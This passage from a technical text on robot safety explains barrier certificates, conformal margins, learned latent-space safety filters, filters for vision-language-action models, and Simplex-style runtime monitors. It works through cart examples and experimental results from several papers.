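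The engineer therefore has to know both a margin that is always safe and leaves a command available, and a limit on how fast the risk can rise. In their simulations, Trakas and colleagues derive this limit from the geometry of the obstacles, the largest possible disturbance and a bound on how quickly its distribution changes. A simulated wheeled robot crossed a maze 200 times with each method, using α₀ = 0.3. The table gives results for a coarse version of the limit and a tight one that uses the details of nearby obstacles.

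| Method | Mean margin, as a share of the safe one | Steps that broke the barrier condition | Runs in which the risk exceeded 0.3 at some step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the safe margin | 100% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 22% | 15.8% | 99.5% |
| Quantile tracking | 50% | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| Tested margins, coarse limit | 97% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Tested margins, tight limit | 52% | 7.4% | 0% |

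With the tight limit, the robot finished in 51.3 seconds on average, about as fast as with quantile tracking and 3 seconds faster than with the safe margin. It never exceeded the permitted risk. With the coarse limit, it gained almost nothing, so the benefit depends on how precisely the engineer knows what can change. Supplying limits smaller than the true ones improved performance further, but the guarantee may no longer hold.

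The permitted risk is also high, at a 30% chance of breaking the barrier condition at each step. A robot that breaks the condition may still be in the safe set, but there is no longer a proof that it stays there. For the whole run, the theorem limits the probability of leaving the safe set to δ + 1 − (1 − α₀)^m, where m is the number of steps after the earliest possible acceptance. With δ = 0.2 and α₀ = 0.3, this limit exceeds 1 after five steps. To keep the α₀ term at 5% over 1,000 steps, α₀ must be about 0.00005. Accepting a margin at that level with δ = 0.05 would take more than 58,000 steps without a single excess, even with the largest permitted λ.

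### A change in a known place

Sometimes the engineer knows where conditions have changed but not how. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) shows how much of an existing probabilistic certificate remains valid in that case. In the paper's example, a robot crosses a warehouse with slippery floors, and the certificate guarantees a probability of at least 0.88 that the robot reaches the next room without hitting a wall.

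The certificate C is at most 1 at the starting states, and its average value falls at every step on the way to the target. An argument like the one for the evidence test shows that the probability of C ever reaching a level L is at most 1/L. C is at least 1/(1 − 0.88) ≈ 8.3 at every unsafe state, so the probability that the robot reaches an unsafe state is at most 0.12.

Now an unidentified obstacle appears in a neighbouring room. The engineer can assume the worst, that the robot fails whenever it enters that room, and look up the lowest value of C there. If this value is C_min and at least 1, the new guarantee is

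min(0.88, 1 − 1/C_min).

In the example it drops to 0.70, which corresponds to a C_min of about 3.3. The calculation needs no retraining, and Lutz and colleagues report that it took about a thousandth as much computation as a new certificate.

The result holds for any change inside the room, from a puddle to a complete blockage, as long as nothing outside the room has changed. If the changed area includes the starting region, where C is at most 1, no useful guarantee remains. A new load on the robot changes its motion everywhere, so the method gives no useful guarantee in that case either.

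### Controllers that stay near their data

A controller can be designed to avoid causing a shift instead of correcting for one. Allowing only commands that are common in the data for the current state is not enough, because such a command can lead to a state where every available command is uncommon in the data. The certificate h = d for the cart fails for the same reason.

Lyapunov density models, which Katie Kang, Sergey Levine and colleagues introduced in 2022, address this by accounting for what the robot will encounter later. They start from an estimate p(x, u) of how densely the data cover each combination of state and command. The model then gives each combination a value, which is the lowest density the robot will encounter from there on if it acts as well as possible to stay where the data are dense. A controller that keeps this value above a threshold can keep the data density above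 that threshold indefinitely. The construction resembles the barrier function for the cart, with data density in place of distance to the wall.

Calculating the value requires an accurate density estimate and a model of the motion, both of which usually come from the same data. They are least reliable at the edge of the data, which is where the constraint has to work. Familiar states can also be unsafe, since the data may include crashes. The method assumes that the world still behaves as it did during data collection. If the state does not include friction, a floor that has since become wet looks just as familiar as before. The section on runtime monitors covers alarms for unfamiliar inputs.

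### How much testing can show

If none of these assumptions is acceptable, an engineer can run the finished system many times and count failures. Suppose 300 independent runs end without a failure. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5% when p exceeds 1%. The engineer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, after n runs without a failure, the limit is about 3/n. One failure in 300 runs raises the limit from about 1% to 1.6%.

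The robot has to complete 30,000 runs without a failure to support the claim that its failure rate is below one in 10,000. At five minutes per run, that takes 104 days of continuous operation. If the engineer changes the controller after a failure, the count starts again.

Hardware tests of learned controllers and certificates usually involve few runs. Derajić's delivery robot, for example, made ten runs with each method. If the runs are independent, the learned filter's advantage over the simplest planner alone has a p-value below 0.001, but its lead over the best unfiltered planner, ten successes to seven, has a p-value of 0.21. Ten runs are therefore enough to show that the filter improved the simplest planner, but not that the filtered planner is better than the best unfiltered one. An engineer would need about 430 runs of each controller to distinguish a 90% success rate from a 95% one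 with reasonable reliability.

Sequential tests can make some of these runs unnecessary. Trakas and colleagues mention recent work that uses them to compare robot policies from independent trials, and their own evidence formula also works for counting failures. Suppose an engineer wants to show that the failure rate is below 10% with δ = 0.05. With the largest permitted λ, she needs 29 successes in a row, the same number as in an ordinary test, but a single failure permanently reduces the evidence to zero. With λ = 0.5, she needs 62 successes if there are no failures, but further successes can make up for a failure. In both cases, she may check the evidence after every run and stop as soon as it is sufficient.

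All these numbers are valid only if the test runs come from the same distribution as the runs in deployment. Shuo Liu's *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* examines what happens when they don't. The paper is about AI agents, but its argument uses only probabilities, so it also applies to robots. Two controllers can behave identically in every situation the tests can produce, while one of them fails in a situation that occurs only in deployment. Their test results then follow the same distribution, so no number of tests can distinguish them.

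If each test run has only a small probability ε of reaching the dangerous situation, detecting the failure reliably takes on the order of 1/ε runs, because the probability that n runs all miss the situation is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a situation that arises once in 1,000 runs, a 95% chance of encountering it at least once requires about 3,000 runs. Engineers can reduce this number by creating the situation on purpose, but only if they have anticipated it.

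Liu concludes that behavioural tests support a claim about deployment only when combined with an assumption that connects tested situations to untested ones. The assumption can restrict the system's structure or come from trusted evidence other than its behaviour. For the cart, the equations of motion and a bound on brake wear provide this connection because they determine its stopping distance at untested speeds. They do not connect the tests to a wet floor if the cart was tested only on a dry one and the bound covers only the brakes.

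## Harms that the safe set does not describe

A certificate protects only against the harm that h describes. The cart's h measures whether the cart can stop before the wall, and its value is the same whether or not the cart is carrying an open pot of hot soup. Full braking keeps h non-negative but can throw the soup over people nearby and burn them, even if the proof is correct and the model, sensors and brakes are perfect.

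### People who move

Hitting a person is the easiest of these harms to specify, because it can be defined by distance. But people move, so the proof depends on an assumption about how they move.

Suppose a person walks towards the cart at 1.6 m/s while the cart drives at 2 m/s. The cart takes 0.5 s to stop. In that time it covers 0.5 m and the person covers 0.8 m, so braking has to start by the time they are 1.3 m apart. The certificate for the wall would allow braking to start at 0.5 m. The cart and the person would then collide 0.15 s later, with the cart still moving at 1.4 m/s.

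The cautious assumption is that a person may walk in any direction at up to some speed w. The barrier function becomes

h = d − v²/(2a) − wv/a,

where the last term is the distance the person can cover while the cart stops. Under full braking, ḣ equals w minus the speed at which the person actually approaches. This is never negative, so the usual proof applies as long as the cart is moving. Once it has stopped, h = d, and the person can bring h to zero by walking into the parked cart. The certificate therefore rules out that a moving cart hits somebody, but not all contact.

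This assumption fails only if somebody moves faster than w, but it slows the robot down. The cart may drive at no more than 1.65 m/s when it is 1 m from a person standing still, compared with 2.8 m/s at the same distance from a wall. A robot arm with slow sensors and brakes might need 0.5 s to stop at any speed. It then could not move while anyone was within 0.8 m, so a person working at a bench 0.7 m away would keep it stopped for as long as they stayed there. Planning ahead makes this worse, because after three seconds a person could be anywhere within 4.8 m, and a robot that avoids all of those places will find no way along an ordinary corridor.

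A robot can instead predict where people will go. Suppose its model predicts that the person will slow to 0.5 m/s to let the cart pass. She would then cover only 0.25 m while the cart stops, so it can wait to brake until the gap is 0.75 m. If she keeps walking at 1.6 m/s, the cart is still moving at 1 m/s when it hits her. Conformal prediction can turn past prediction errors into a margin, but people react to robots, so here too a new margin can change their behavior and make the errors used to calculate it unrepresentative.

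Another option is to trust the prediction until the person departs from it, and then assume the worst. This works only if the cart still has its 1.3 m when it detects the departure. It is therefore safer to use predictions to choose a route and the worst-case rule to brake, since that rule has to cover only the next half second.

### Harms that are not distances

Engineers can also write down a variable for some other harms. A gripper avoids crushing an object if h = F_max − F stays non-negative, where F is the grip force and F_max is the most force the object can withstand. But F_max is much lower for a ripe peach than for a tin of soup, so the robot has to identify what it is holding.

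For toppling, the variable is the tilt angle. A cereal box 6 cm deep and 30 cm tall, with its centre of mass in the middle, falls over once it leans more than about 11°, and a box that is already swinging can fall from a smaller angle. Knoedler and colleagues define failure by this angle and use a physics simulator to predict it. For each of nine candidate commands, their filter simulates one step followed by a backup manoeuvre in which the arm retracts, and records the largest tilt. The cart's h was computed the same way, but with a formula for the stopping distance instead of a simulator. With 50 variations of the disturbance, each update takes 500 simulations and about 45 milliseconds.

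In simulation, the filter was safe in 92% of 50 trials when the mass of the box was known only to be between 1.3 and 1.7 kg. The hardware results are two example trials. The guarantee covers the simulated motion at the sampled times, and on the real arm it also assumed that the box's weight and dimensions were known.

The robot's state has no variable that measures whether a bag of sweets has spilled. To define a safe set that excludes spills, an engineer would need the position of every sweet and a model of how the soft packaging folds when a gripper pulls it, even though anyone can see in a photograph that the sweets are on the table.

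### A filter that learns from labelled images

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a safety filter built from photographs. In the hardware experiment, a robot arm has to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any.

The team recorded 1,300 runs with two cameras: 1,000 of random motions, 150 of successful lifts and 150 of lifts that spilled. They used these runs to train a world model with two parts. An encoder compresses the camera images into a latent state z, a list of numbers that represents the physical state. A transition model predicts the next latent state, z′, from the recent latent states and the command.

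Next, people labelled the images in which sweets had visibly spilled. A small network ℓ(z) learned to be positive for safe images and negative for failures. Its training loss is

average of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) over safe images + average of max(0, δ + ℓ(z)) over failures,

where the constant δ > 0 prevents the network from outputting zero everywhere.

The label identifies a spill only once it has happened, which is too late. If the arm has jerked the bottom of the bag upwards, the sweets will fall out whatever it does next. The method therefore computes a second function,

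V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over commands of V(z′)}.

V is the worst label that the robot will encounter from z onwards if it takes the best actions for avoiding failure. A negative V means that failure is unavoidable. This calculation is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, and it also applies to ordinary states. For the cart, with ℓ = d, it gives V = d − v²/(2a), which is the barrier function from the first section. The latent state has too many entries for an exact solution, so the team approximated V by reinforcement learning on motions that the world model predicted. The same training produced a safety controller that acts to keep V high.

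When the robot runs, the filter predicts the next latent state under the proposed command. If V at that state is above a threshold (0.3 on the hardware), the filter passes the command to the robot. Otherwise the safety controller takes over. Unlike the quadratic program, this filter does not compute the smallest change that would make the command safe.

In a simulated task, the arm had to lift a block from between two others. The label registered a failure at step 28, when the neighbouring blocks had fallen, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

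### The Skittles experiment

For the main hardware test, the team trained a deliberately bad controller. Its demonstrators lifted the bag by the closed end while the opening was sealed from the inside, so the training data had no examples of the spill this causes when the bag is open. On an open bag, the controller spilled in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the contents. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15 runs (p = 0.03). Three of those four spills lost a single Skittle, and the fourth lost 24% of the bag.

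A good controller, which held the bag by the middle, lost one Skittle in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. The filter also prevented spills when the Skittles bag was a different colour and when the tablecloth was black. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder encoded the new bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but the transition model had no data on how the new bags move.

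### Where the guarantee now comes from

If V satisfied its equation exactly, a robot that started with V ≥ 0 could always avoid a negative label. This would guarantee "no spill" only if several other conditions also held.

The label has to be right for every image, including kinds of spill that nobody recorded. The label also defines what counts as harm. Nakamura and colleagues counted a single spilled Skittle as a failure, whereas a later experiment with rice allowed up to five grains. The latent state has to contain whatever determines whether a spill will happen, and the transition model has to predict correctly how the latent state changes. The learned V also has to satisfy its equation at every latent state the robot reaches, and nobody has verified this. Each latent state on the hardware is an array of nearly 100,000 numbers, while the verifiers described earlier slow down at ten state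 variables.

A simulated car, for which the exact answer is known, gives some idea of the size of these errors. Nakamura and colleagues chose 250 starting states from which a perfect controller can avoid an obstacle. A controller learned with the true state and the true equations of motion kept the car safe in 246 of these cases, and one learned from images did so in 240. So reinforcement learning alone accounts for four failures, and replacing the true state and equations with learned ones accounts for another six. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the method currently has no formal assurance.

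Because the yes/no label jumps at the moment of failure, V also gives little warning beforehand and cannot show which of two safe commands is safer. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, V is only as smooth as the label function. In the paper's example, a switching filter prevents the spill but also stops the robot from lifting the bag.

### Unfamiliar situations and wrong predictions

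A world model can predict a safe outcome because its data contain no unsafe one. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car that drives into a hazard missing from the data. In the world model's next predicted image, the car is somewhere else, out of danger.

Their filter, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. It trains several networks to predict the next latent state, each as a probability distribution, and measures how much they disagree. Randomness that every network predicts, such as the bounce of a falling block, should not count as disagreement. The measure therefore takes the uncertainty of the pooled prediction and subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual ones. If the result u exceeds a threshold ε, the state counts as a failure, so the new label function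 is

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

with a constant κ > 0. The calculation of V then proceeds as before and steers the robot away from spills and from the unknown alike.

The table shows 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block from a stack of three.

| Filter | Failed (%) | Succeeded (%) | Ran out of time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 58 | 1 |
| Original latent filter | 30 | 68 | 1 |
| UNISafe | 20 | 72 | 8 |
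| UNISafe without subtracting the noise | 18 | 54 | 28 |

Conformal prediction sets the threshold ε and limits how often the filter rejects a familiar transition. It does not limit how many unfamiliar transitions the filter misses, because the calibration data contain none. Seo and colleagues describe this guarantee as an assurance for one component, not for the whole system.

Several networks can also give the same wrong answer. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) put a slippery patch in a simulated car's path, and the patch made the car travel 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The measure of disagreement between the networks was about the same inside the patch as outside, and the car crashed when it used UNISafe.

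Their own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one that the encoder computes from the next image. The adaptive conformal method described earlier uses the recent errors to set the radius of a ball around the next prediction. The filter then uses the lowest V in that ball. This is the same worst-state rule used for the cart's sensor errors, applied to a latent state.

Cao and Bansal replayed recorded failures on a real arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and counted how many each filter prevented. When the world model received images ten frames old, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others. For ten-second runs with their hardware settings, the theorem behind the method guarantees only that the prediction error stays inside the ball for at least 44% of the steps, in at least 75% of runs. It also assumes that the runs resemble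 the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter intervenes. Cao and Bansal say that their method reacts to errors after they appear and gives no formal safety guarantee.

### Harms that the camera cannot see

A robot that hands someone a hot mug needs the mug's temperature, which an ordinary camera does not measure. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested a similar case, in which a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. The arm failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials with a filter trained on colour images, but lifted it every time with a filter that also used an infrared camera.

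A classifier that used the colour images identified overheating with 87% accuracy, but this figure hid the problem. The average of its accuracy on safe images and its accuracy on unsafe images was only 63%. The team improved the filter by training the world model to predict infrared images from colour ones. Using only colour images at run time, the robot then lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but at widely varying temperatures and often too early.

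In another experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A spill was clearly visible in the images once it happened, but there was no sign of it beforehand. For more than half of the motions that caused a spill, the world model's predicted probability of a spill was below 20%. Kim and colleagues used 50 recorded spills to set a stricter threshold by conformal prediction, aiming to let through at most about 12% of the motions that would cause a spill.

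With the new threshold, the full bottle spilled in 14% of 50 runs, close to the target. But the filter also blocked 82% of pours from the empty bottle, which were harmless. Adding a touch sensor to the gripper reduced these blocked pours to 40%, while the full bottle still spilled in 14% of runs. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes the same effect more generally. If the latent state does not distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one, no threshold can make the filter reliably refuse the dangerous one without also refusing the safe one.

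### Barrier filters on vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. An instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" does not mention a glass nearby. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) tested a VLA model called π0.5 in simulated scenes that contained a hazard, usually a moving one. The robot completed its task in 63% of episodes and disturbed the hazard in 66%.

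The filter leaves the VLA model unchanged and corrects its commands. At the start of an episode, a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, identifies the hazard from the instruction and the scene. A detector finds that object in the camera images, and the filter uses depth measurements to enclose it in an ellipsoid. Five more ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. A quadratic program then keeps these five apart from the hazard, with one barrier condition for each. As the hazard moves, the filter tracks points in the image to update the hazard's ellipsoid.

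The filter extends AEGIS, an earlier filter that keeps only the end of the arm away from the hazard. The table gives the share of simulated episodes that had a collision for four of the six kinds of motion.

| Motion of the hazard | No filter (%) | AEGIS, adapted (%) | Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm, one way | 72.8 | 42.5 | 25.3 |
| 150 mm, one way | 53.0 | 40.2 | 24.5 |
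| 300 mm, one way | 46.0 | 29.2 | 22.4 |
| 300 mm, back and forth | 59.6 | 41.7 | 36.5 |

Across all six conditions, the collision rate fell from 66% to 27%, and the share of episodes completed without a collision rose from 29% to 50%. A physical arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 episodes without the filter and in 3 of 16 with it.

Agarwal and Raghunathan prove that the five ellipsoids never touch the hazard's ellipsoid if the hazard stays still, the filter knows the state and every shape exactly, the arm starts in the safe set, and the program always has a solution and acts in continuous time. None of these conditions holds exactly in the real system, so they treat the reduction in collisions as an experimental result. When the program has no solution, the robot carries out the original command. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoids, so the proof would not cover them even if every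 condition held.

The hazards are chosen before any of this, and no proof covers that choice. If the vision-language model identifies the vase but misses the candle, the quadratic program will keep the arm away from the vase and may push it into the candle. If the model identified the right object in 95% of scenes, even a perfect barrier would leave the other 5% unprotected. Keeping away from the hazard can also be the wrong rule, since a robot that hands over a knife has to touch the handle. Agarwal and Raghunathan note that tasks involving contact with the hazard need a different kind of constraint.

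Related filters choose or apply the constraint differently, but they also protect only the object that the perception system selected, however exact the barrier condition is. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) guides the filter with the VLA model's own attention, the internal weights that show which parts of the image influence its output. VLA models usually output several motions at once, so *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) applies a distance-based barrier condition to the whole group. In its test on a real robot, the arm went around a bottle and finished its task.

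### What a learned definition of harm is worth

The case for these methods is that a filter that prevents most spills is better than none, and the alternative often offers no protection. A filter based on distance would have allowed all 11 spills in the Skittles experiment, since the arm is supposed to touch the bag. Similarly, a proof that a robot avoids collisions is of little use if the robot scalds people.

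One objection to a filter that relies on a learned label of harm is that its failure rate can be estimated only by counting failures. Four spills in 15 runs give a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 55% for the true spill rate, and that interval applies only to one bag on one table. Omissions are also harder to find than in a hand-written h, where an engineer can see which term is missing, because the learned definition of harm is spread over thousands of images.

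A learned definition is also hard to change. Knoedler and colleagues tested a neural barrier function trained on the latent state of a simulated car with two obstacles. It kept the car safe in all 100 runs. They then replaced the two obstacles with one and retrained the world model and the failure label, but not the barrier function. The car was then safe in only 11% of runs. Their own filter, which simulates the consequences again at each step, kept it safe in 94%. *AnySafe* (2025) addresses the problem by training one filter for many possible constraints. The user shows it an image of the failure to avoid, and a calibrated threshold determines how similar a situation must be to count as that failure.

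An engineer can keep hand-written conditions for harms that can be specified, such as hitting a person or exceeding a grip force, and add a learned filter for the rest. The two can conflict, for example if the quickest way to stop a bag of sweets from spilling is to swing it towards somebody's face. The hand-written filter should therefore act last, so that the command the motors receive satisfies its conditions and the proof that the robot won't hit anyone still holds, even if the sweets spill.

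## Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

A program on the robot can check a certificate's inequality at each state the robot reaches, even if nobody has proved the inequality for a whole region. This takes far less computation than verification, because a robot visits only a tiny fraction of its possible states. But the robot also needs a second controller to take over when the check fails, and that controller must still be able to keep the robot safe from its current state.

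### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for this is the Simplex architecture. As *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes it, a high-performance controller, often a neural network, does the work, a simpler fallback controller provides the safety, and a decision module switches between them. The safety proof depends on the recoverable set R, which contains the states from which the fallback controller keeps the robot safe from then on. At each update:

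1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module uses a model to predict the state that this command would lead to.
3. If the predicted state is in R, the module sends the command to the motors.
4. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over, until a separate rule returns control to the learned one.

A robot that starts in R stays in R, because every command that passes the check leads to a state in R, and the fallback controller keeps the robot there. The proof needs no assumption about the learned controller. For the cart, the fallback is full braking, and R is the set of states where h = d − v²/(2a) is non-negative.

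*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) requires a switch to the fallback controller whenever the predicted state lies outside R, but also allows earlier switches. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* uses barrier certificates to prove that the fallback controller is safe. The certificate applies to a simple controller, which is usually much easier to verify than a neural network.

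A safety filter adjusts a command, whereas Simplex replaces it. When the cart is 1 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, the filter already makes it brake at 2 m/s². Under Simplex, the cart could keep moving at that speed until it is 0.5 m from the wall, then brake at full force.

In practice the module has to switch earlier, because it checks only at intervals and the brakes respond late. Suppose the checks are 0.1 s apart, the brakes need another 0.05 s, and the learned controller may accelerate at up to 1 m/s². In 0.15 s the cart could travel 0.31 m and reach 2.15 m/s, from which it needs 0.58 m to stop. The module must therefore switch at 0.89 m. In *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, Nigam and Talcott (2023) automatically generate proofs that the module samples often enough and that the recovery finishes within a bounded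 time.

Returning control to the high-performance controller requires a separate rule, because a robot that does so at the boundary of R may have to switch again at the next update. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) extends the design to several fallback controllers. For each one, the program estimates the current parameter values and computes the region from which that controller can recover. It then selects the fastest controller that can recover from the current state, so that the high-performance controller regains control sooner.

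### What different monitors detect

A decision module that checks only R can miss a fault in the model that R depends on. Other monitors check for evidence of such faults.

One kind of runtime monitor checks the certificate inequality against measured motion. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) describes one, CertPM, that doesn't need equations of motion. It estimates ḣ by dividing the change in h between two successive measurements by the time between them, and it raises an alarm if h is negative or the estimate is too low.

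Suppose the cart has the worn brakes from earlier, which deliver three quarters of each command. At 1 m and 2 m/s, the filter commands 2 m/s² of braking and the cart gets 1.5. The margin h then falls at 1.25 m/s, but the certificate allows only 1 m/s. CertPM can detect this violation while the cart still has room to stop. However, its estimate of ḣ has an error that can hide a small violation. If a cart with good brakes slows at 2 m/s² and the measurements are 0.1 s apart, the estimate is 0.05 m/s too high.

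Another kind of monitor compares the predicted next state with the measured one. A growing difference indicates that the model is wrong, even if the robot is still far from danger. Conformal prediction can set the alarm threshold from past runs. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) presents a data-driven monitor for test pilots, who fly manoeuvres on aircraft with uncertain parameters and need clear criteria for warning them before a safety violation.

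Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data. A detector can measure how far a camera image lies from the training images, usually in the feature space of a neural network, or estimate how probable the image is. It can also use the learned model's uncertainty, such as the disagreement between several networks. But *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* notes that classifiers are often confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs, and argues that flagging such inputs is not enough. An error that is harmless in an empty hall, such as a misread distance, can be dangerous next to a wall, because its effect on the robot's decisions depends on the current state and the rest of the system.

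The table shows how the monitors would respond to four situations on the cart.

| Situation | Certificate inequality | Prediction error | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn brakes | Alarm once the cart brakes | Alarm once the cart brakes | No alarm |
| Learned controller accelerates close to the wall | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Measured distance always 1 m too long | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm only if the images look unusual |
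| New poster on the wall, distance correct | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm |

The first two monitors do not detect the constant distance error because they use changes in the measured distance, which a constant error does not affect. This is the most dangerous of the four situations, since the true distance is a metre shorter than the measured one.

### When the alarm comes too late

If a Simplex cart moving at 2 m/s first brakes at h = 0, its worn brakes become apparent only 0.5 m from the wall, when it needs 0.67 m to stop. The alarm may be immediate and correct, but the cart is already braking at full force and still hits the wall. To prevent this, the cart needs a reserve of at least 17 cm when braking begins.

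Braking earlier helps only if the monitor can detect the fault quickly. Suppose the cart starts braking 1 m from the wall with a constant command of 2 m/s². Each speed reading may be wrong by 0.1 m/s, so the change in speed between two readings may be wrong by 0.2 m/s. If worn brakes make the deceleration differ from the prediction by 0.5 m/s², the monitor needs 0.4 s of readings to distinguish that difference from measurement error. By then the cart is 0.32 m from the wall, moving at 1.4 m/s, and needs 0.33 m to stop.

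The engineer can have the cart test its brakes farther from the wall. A full-force test reveals the same wear in 0.2 s. A gentler test is less disruptive but can miss a different fault, in which the brakes follow gentle commands exactly but cannot slow the cart at more than 3 m/s².

Yu and colleagues also propose PredPM, a monitor that estimates how soon the robot could reach an unsafe state. It searches for the acceleration, within a given limit, that would bring the robot there soonest. It does the same for states where h is negative and for states where the barrier inequality fails, and raises an alarm if too little time remains. In the two simulated runs they show, the warning based on h came before the robot reached the unsafe region. Because PredPM finds these times by gradient descent, the true times could be shorter than its estimates.

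### Verifying the certificate ahead of the robot

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, replace the estimate with a proof that covers only the near future. Their monitor uses the limits on the robot's commands to compute a cone containing every state the robot could reach within a chosen time. If the cone touches the unsafe set, the monitor finds a point where h = 0 between the robot and the unsafe state. It then checks the barrier condition on the linear piece of the ReLU network that contains this point, and on neighbouring pieces inside the cone.

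To guarantee a warning H seconds ahead, each check has to cover H seconds plus two monitoring intervals, one for the computation and one for the wait until the next result is ready. H should be at least as long as the fallback takes. The cart at 2 m/s needs 0.5 s to stop, or 0.67 s with worn brakes.

The team tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another satellite. The system had six state variables and received a command every 0.1 seconds. For a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, verifying the whole region was still unfinished after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even with a 20-second lookahead.

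Henzinger and colleagues use a grid to illustrate the reduction in computation. With 100 points per axis, a region with six variables needs 10¹² points, while a single path through it needs about 100. But the path isn't known in advance, so the monitor has to check the whole cone of possible paths, and its computation grows with the look-ahead time. The cone is also based on a model of the satellite, so if the thrusters were stronger than the model assumes, the satellite could leave the cone and the proof would not cover its motion. Henzinger and colleagues also acknowledge that a fallback may not react in time if the robot is already close to the edge of its safe set when the warning comes.

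### False alarms and missed alarms

The monitor also warns more often when it looks further ahead. For a certificate that full verification had shown to be invalid, it warned in 5 of 323 simulated runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, in 31 at 8 seconds and in 181 at 20 seconds. These counts do not separate runs that would have become unsafe from runs that would have ended well, so they are not false-alarm rates.

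The opaque-bottle experiment in the previous section gives both error rates for a physical robot. Adding a touch sensor cut blocked harmless pours from 82% to 40%, while the share of spills stayed at 14%. Better information can therefore reduce one error without increasing the other, which changing the threshold alone cannot do.

An alarm can also correctly detect that the certificate's condition is violated when the robot is not in danger. A monitor that stopped the delivery robot whenever h < 0 would have interrupted some of its collision-free runs with the lidar filter.

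Small error rates add up because monitors run continuously. A monitor that checks ten times per second and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of checks raises 36 false alarms an hour. If each one stops the cart for ten seconds, the cart stands still for six minutes of every hour. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove most false alarms if the errors are independent, but it would delay the response by 0.2 s, during which a cart moving at 2 m/s travels 0.4 m.

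A robot that stops constantly may have an excellent safety record but be useless. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends that evaluations report false alarms and delays together with task success and successful recoveries.

### Retraining on violations

The states that trigger a monitor are also useful training data. Yu and colleagues run the robot from many starting states, collect every state at which CertPM or PredPM raises an alarm, and retrain the controller and certificate on those states with the usual loss, which has a term for each violated condition. Verification uses a similar counterexample loop, but here the counterexamples come from observed motion, so the method doesn't need equations of motion.

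They tested it on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The table compares the original networks with those retrained after 1,000 monitored runs. All figures are shares of flight time, averaged over 50 further runs.

| Training data added | Outside the unsafe set (%) | h ≥ 0 (%) | Barrier condition on ḣ holds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.99 | 87.03 | 45.38 |
| States inside the unsafe set only | 96.61 | not reported | not reported |
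| CertPM alarms | 99.13 | 100.00 | 90.66 |
| PredPM alarms, strictest setting | 99.09 | 100.00 | 91.67 |

The certificate made the data more informative. Retraining on the 548 states that CertPM collected reduced the drone's time in the unsafe set to 0.87%, compared with 3.39% after retraining on the 878 states collected by the method that looked only for unsafe states. The certificate's inequality is often violated before the drone reaches the unsafe set, when a different command could still help.

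The repaired certificate is still not a proof, because the barrier condition fails during about 9% of flight time. Yu and colleagues give no guarantee for the repaired networks and note that retraining could in principle make a controller worse, though they never observed this. They recommend the method for controllers already safe at least 90% of the time.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* had earlier combined retraining with a fallback. When the learned controller proposes an action from which the fallback could not recover, the fallback takes over and the program adds the action to the training data with a penalty. This is a safer way to learn during operation because the Simplex proof does not depend on the learned controller, so changing the controller's weights does not invalidate it.

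### A certificate for the recovery alone

A fallback certificate can also determine how long an aggressive controller may run. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a contraction metric to prove that, under the recovery controller, the robot converges to a reference path from anywhere inside a tube around that path. The aggressive controller can do anything as long as the robot remains in the tube. The program uses the robot's predicted motion to calculate when it would leave the tube, which is the latest certified time to switch, and schedules the switch before then.

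The guarantee tolerates some model error, as the contraction tube around a planned path does. If distances measured in the metric shrink at rate λ, the robot stays inside a tube of radius ρ as long as errors push it away from the reference at a speed of at most λρ in the same metric.

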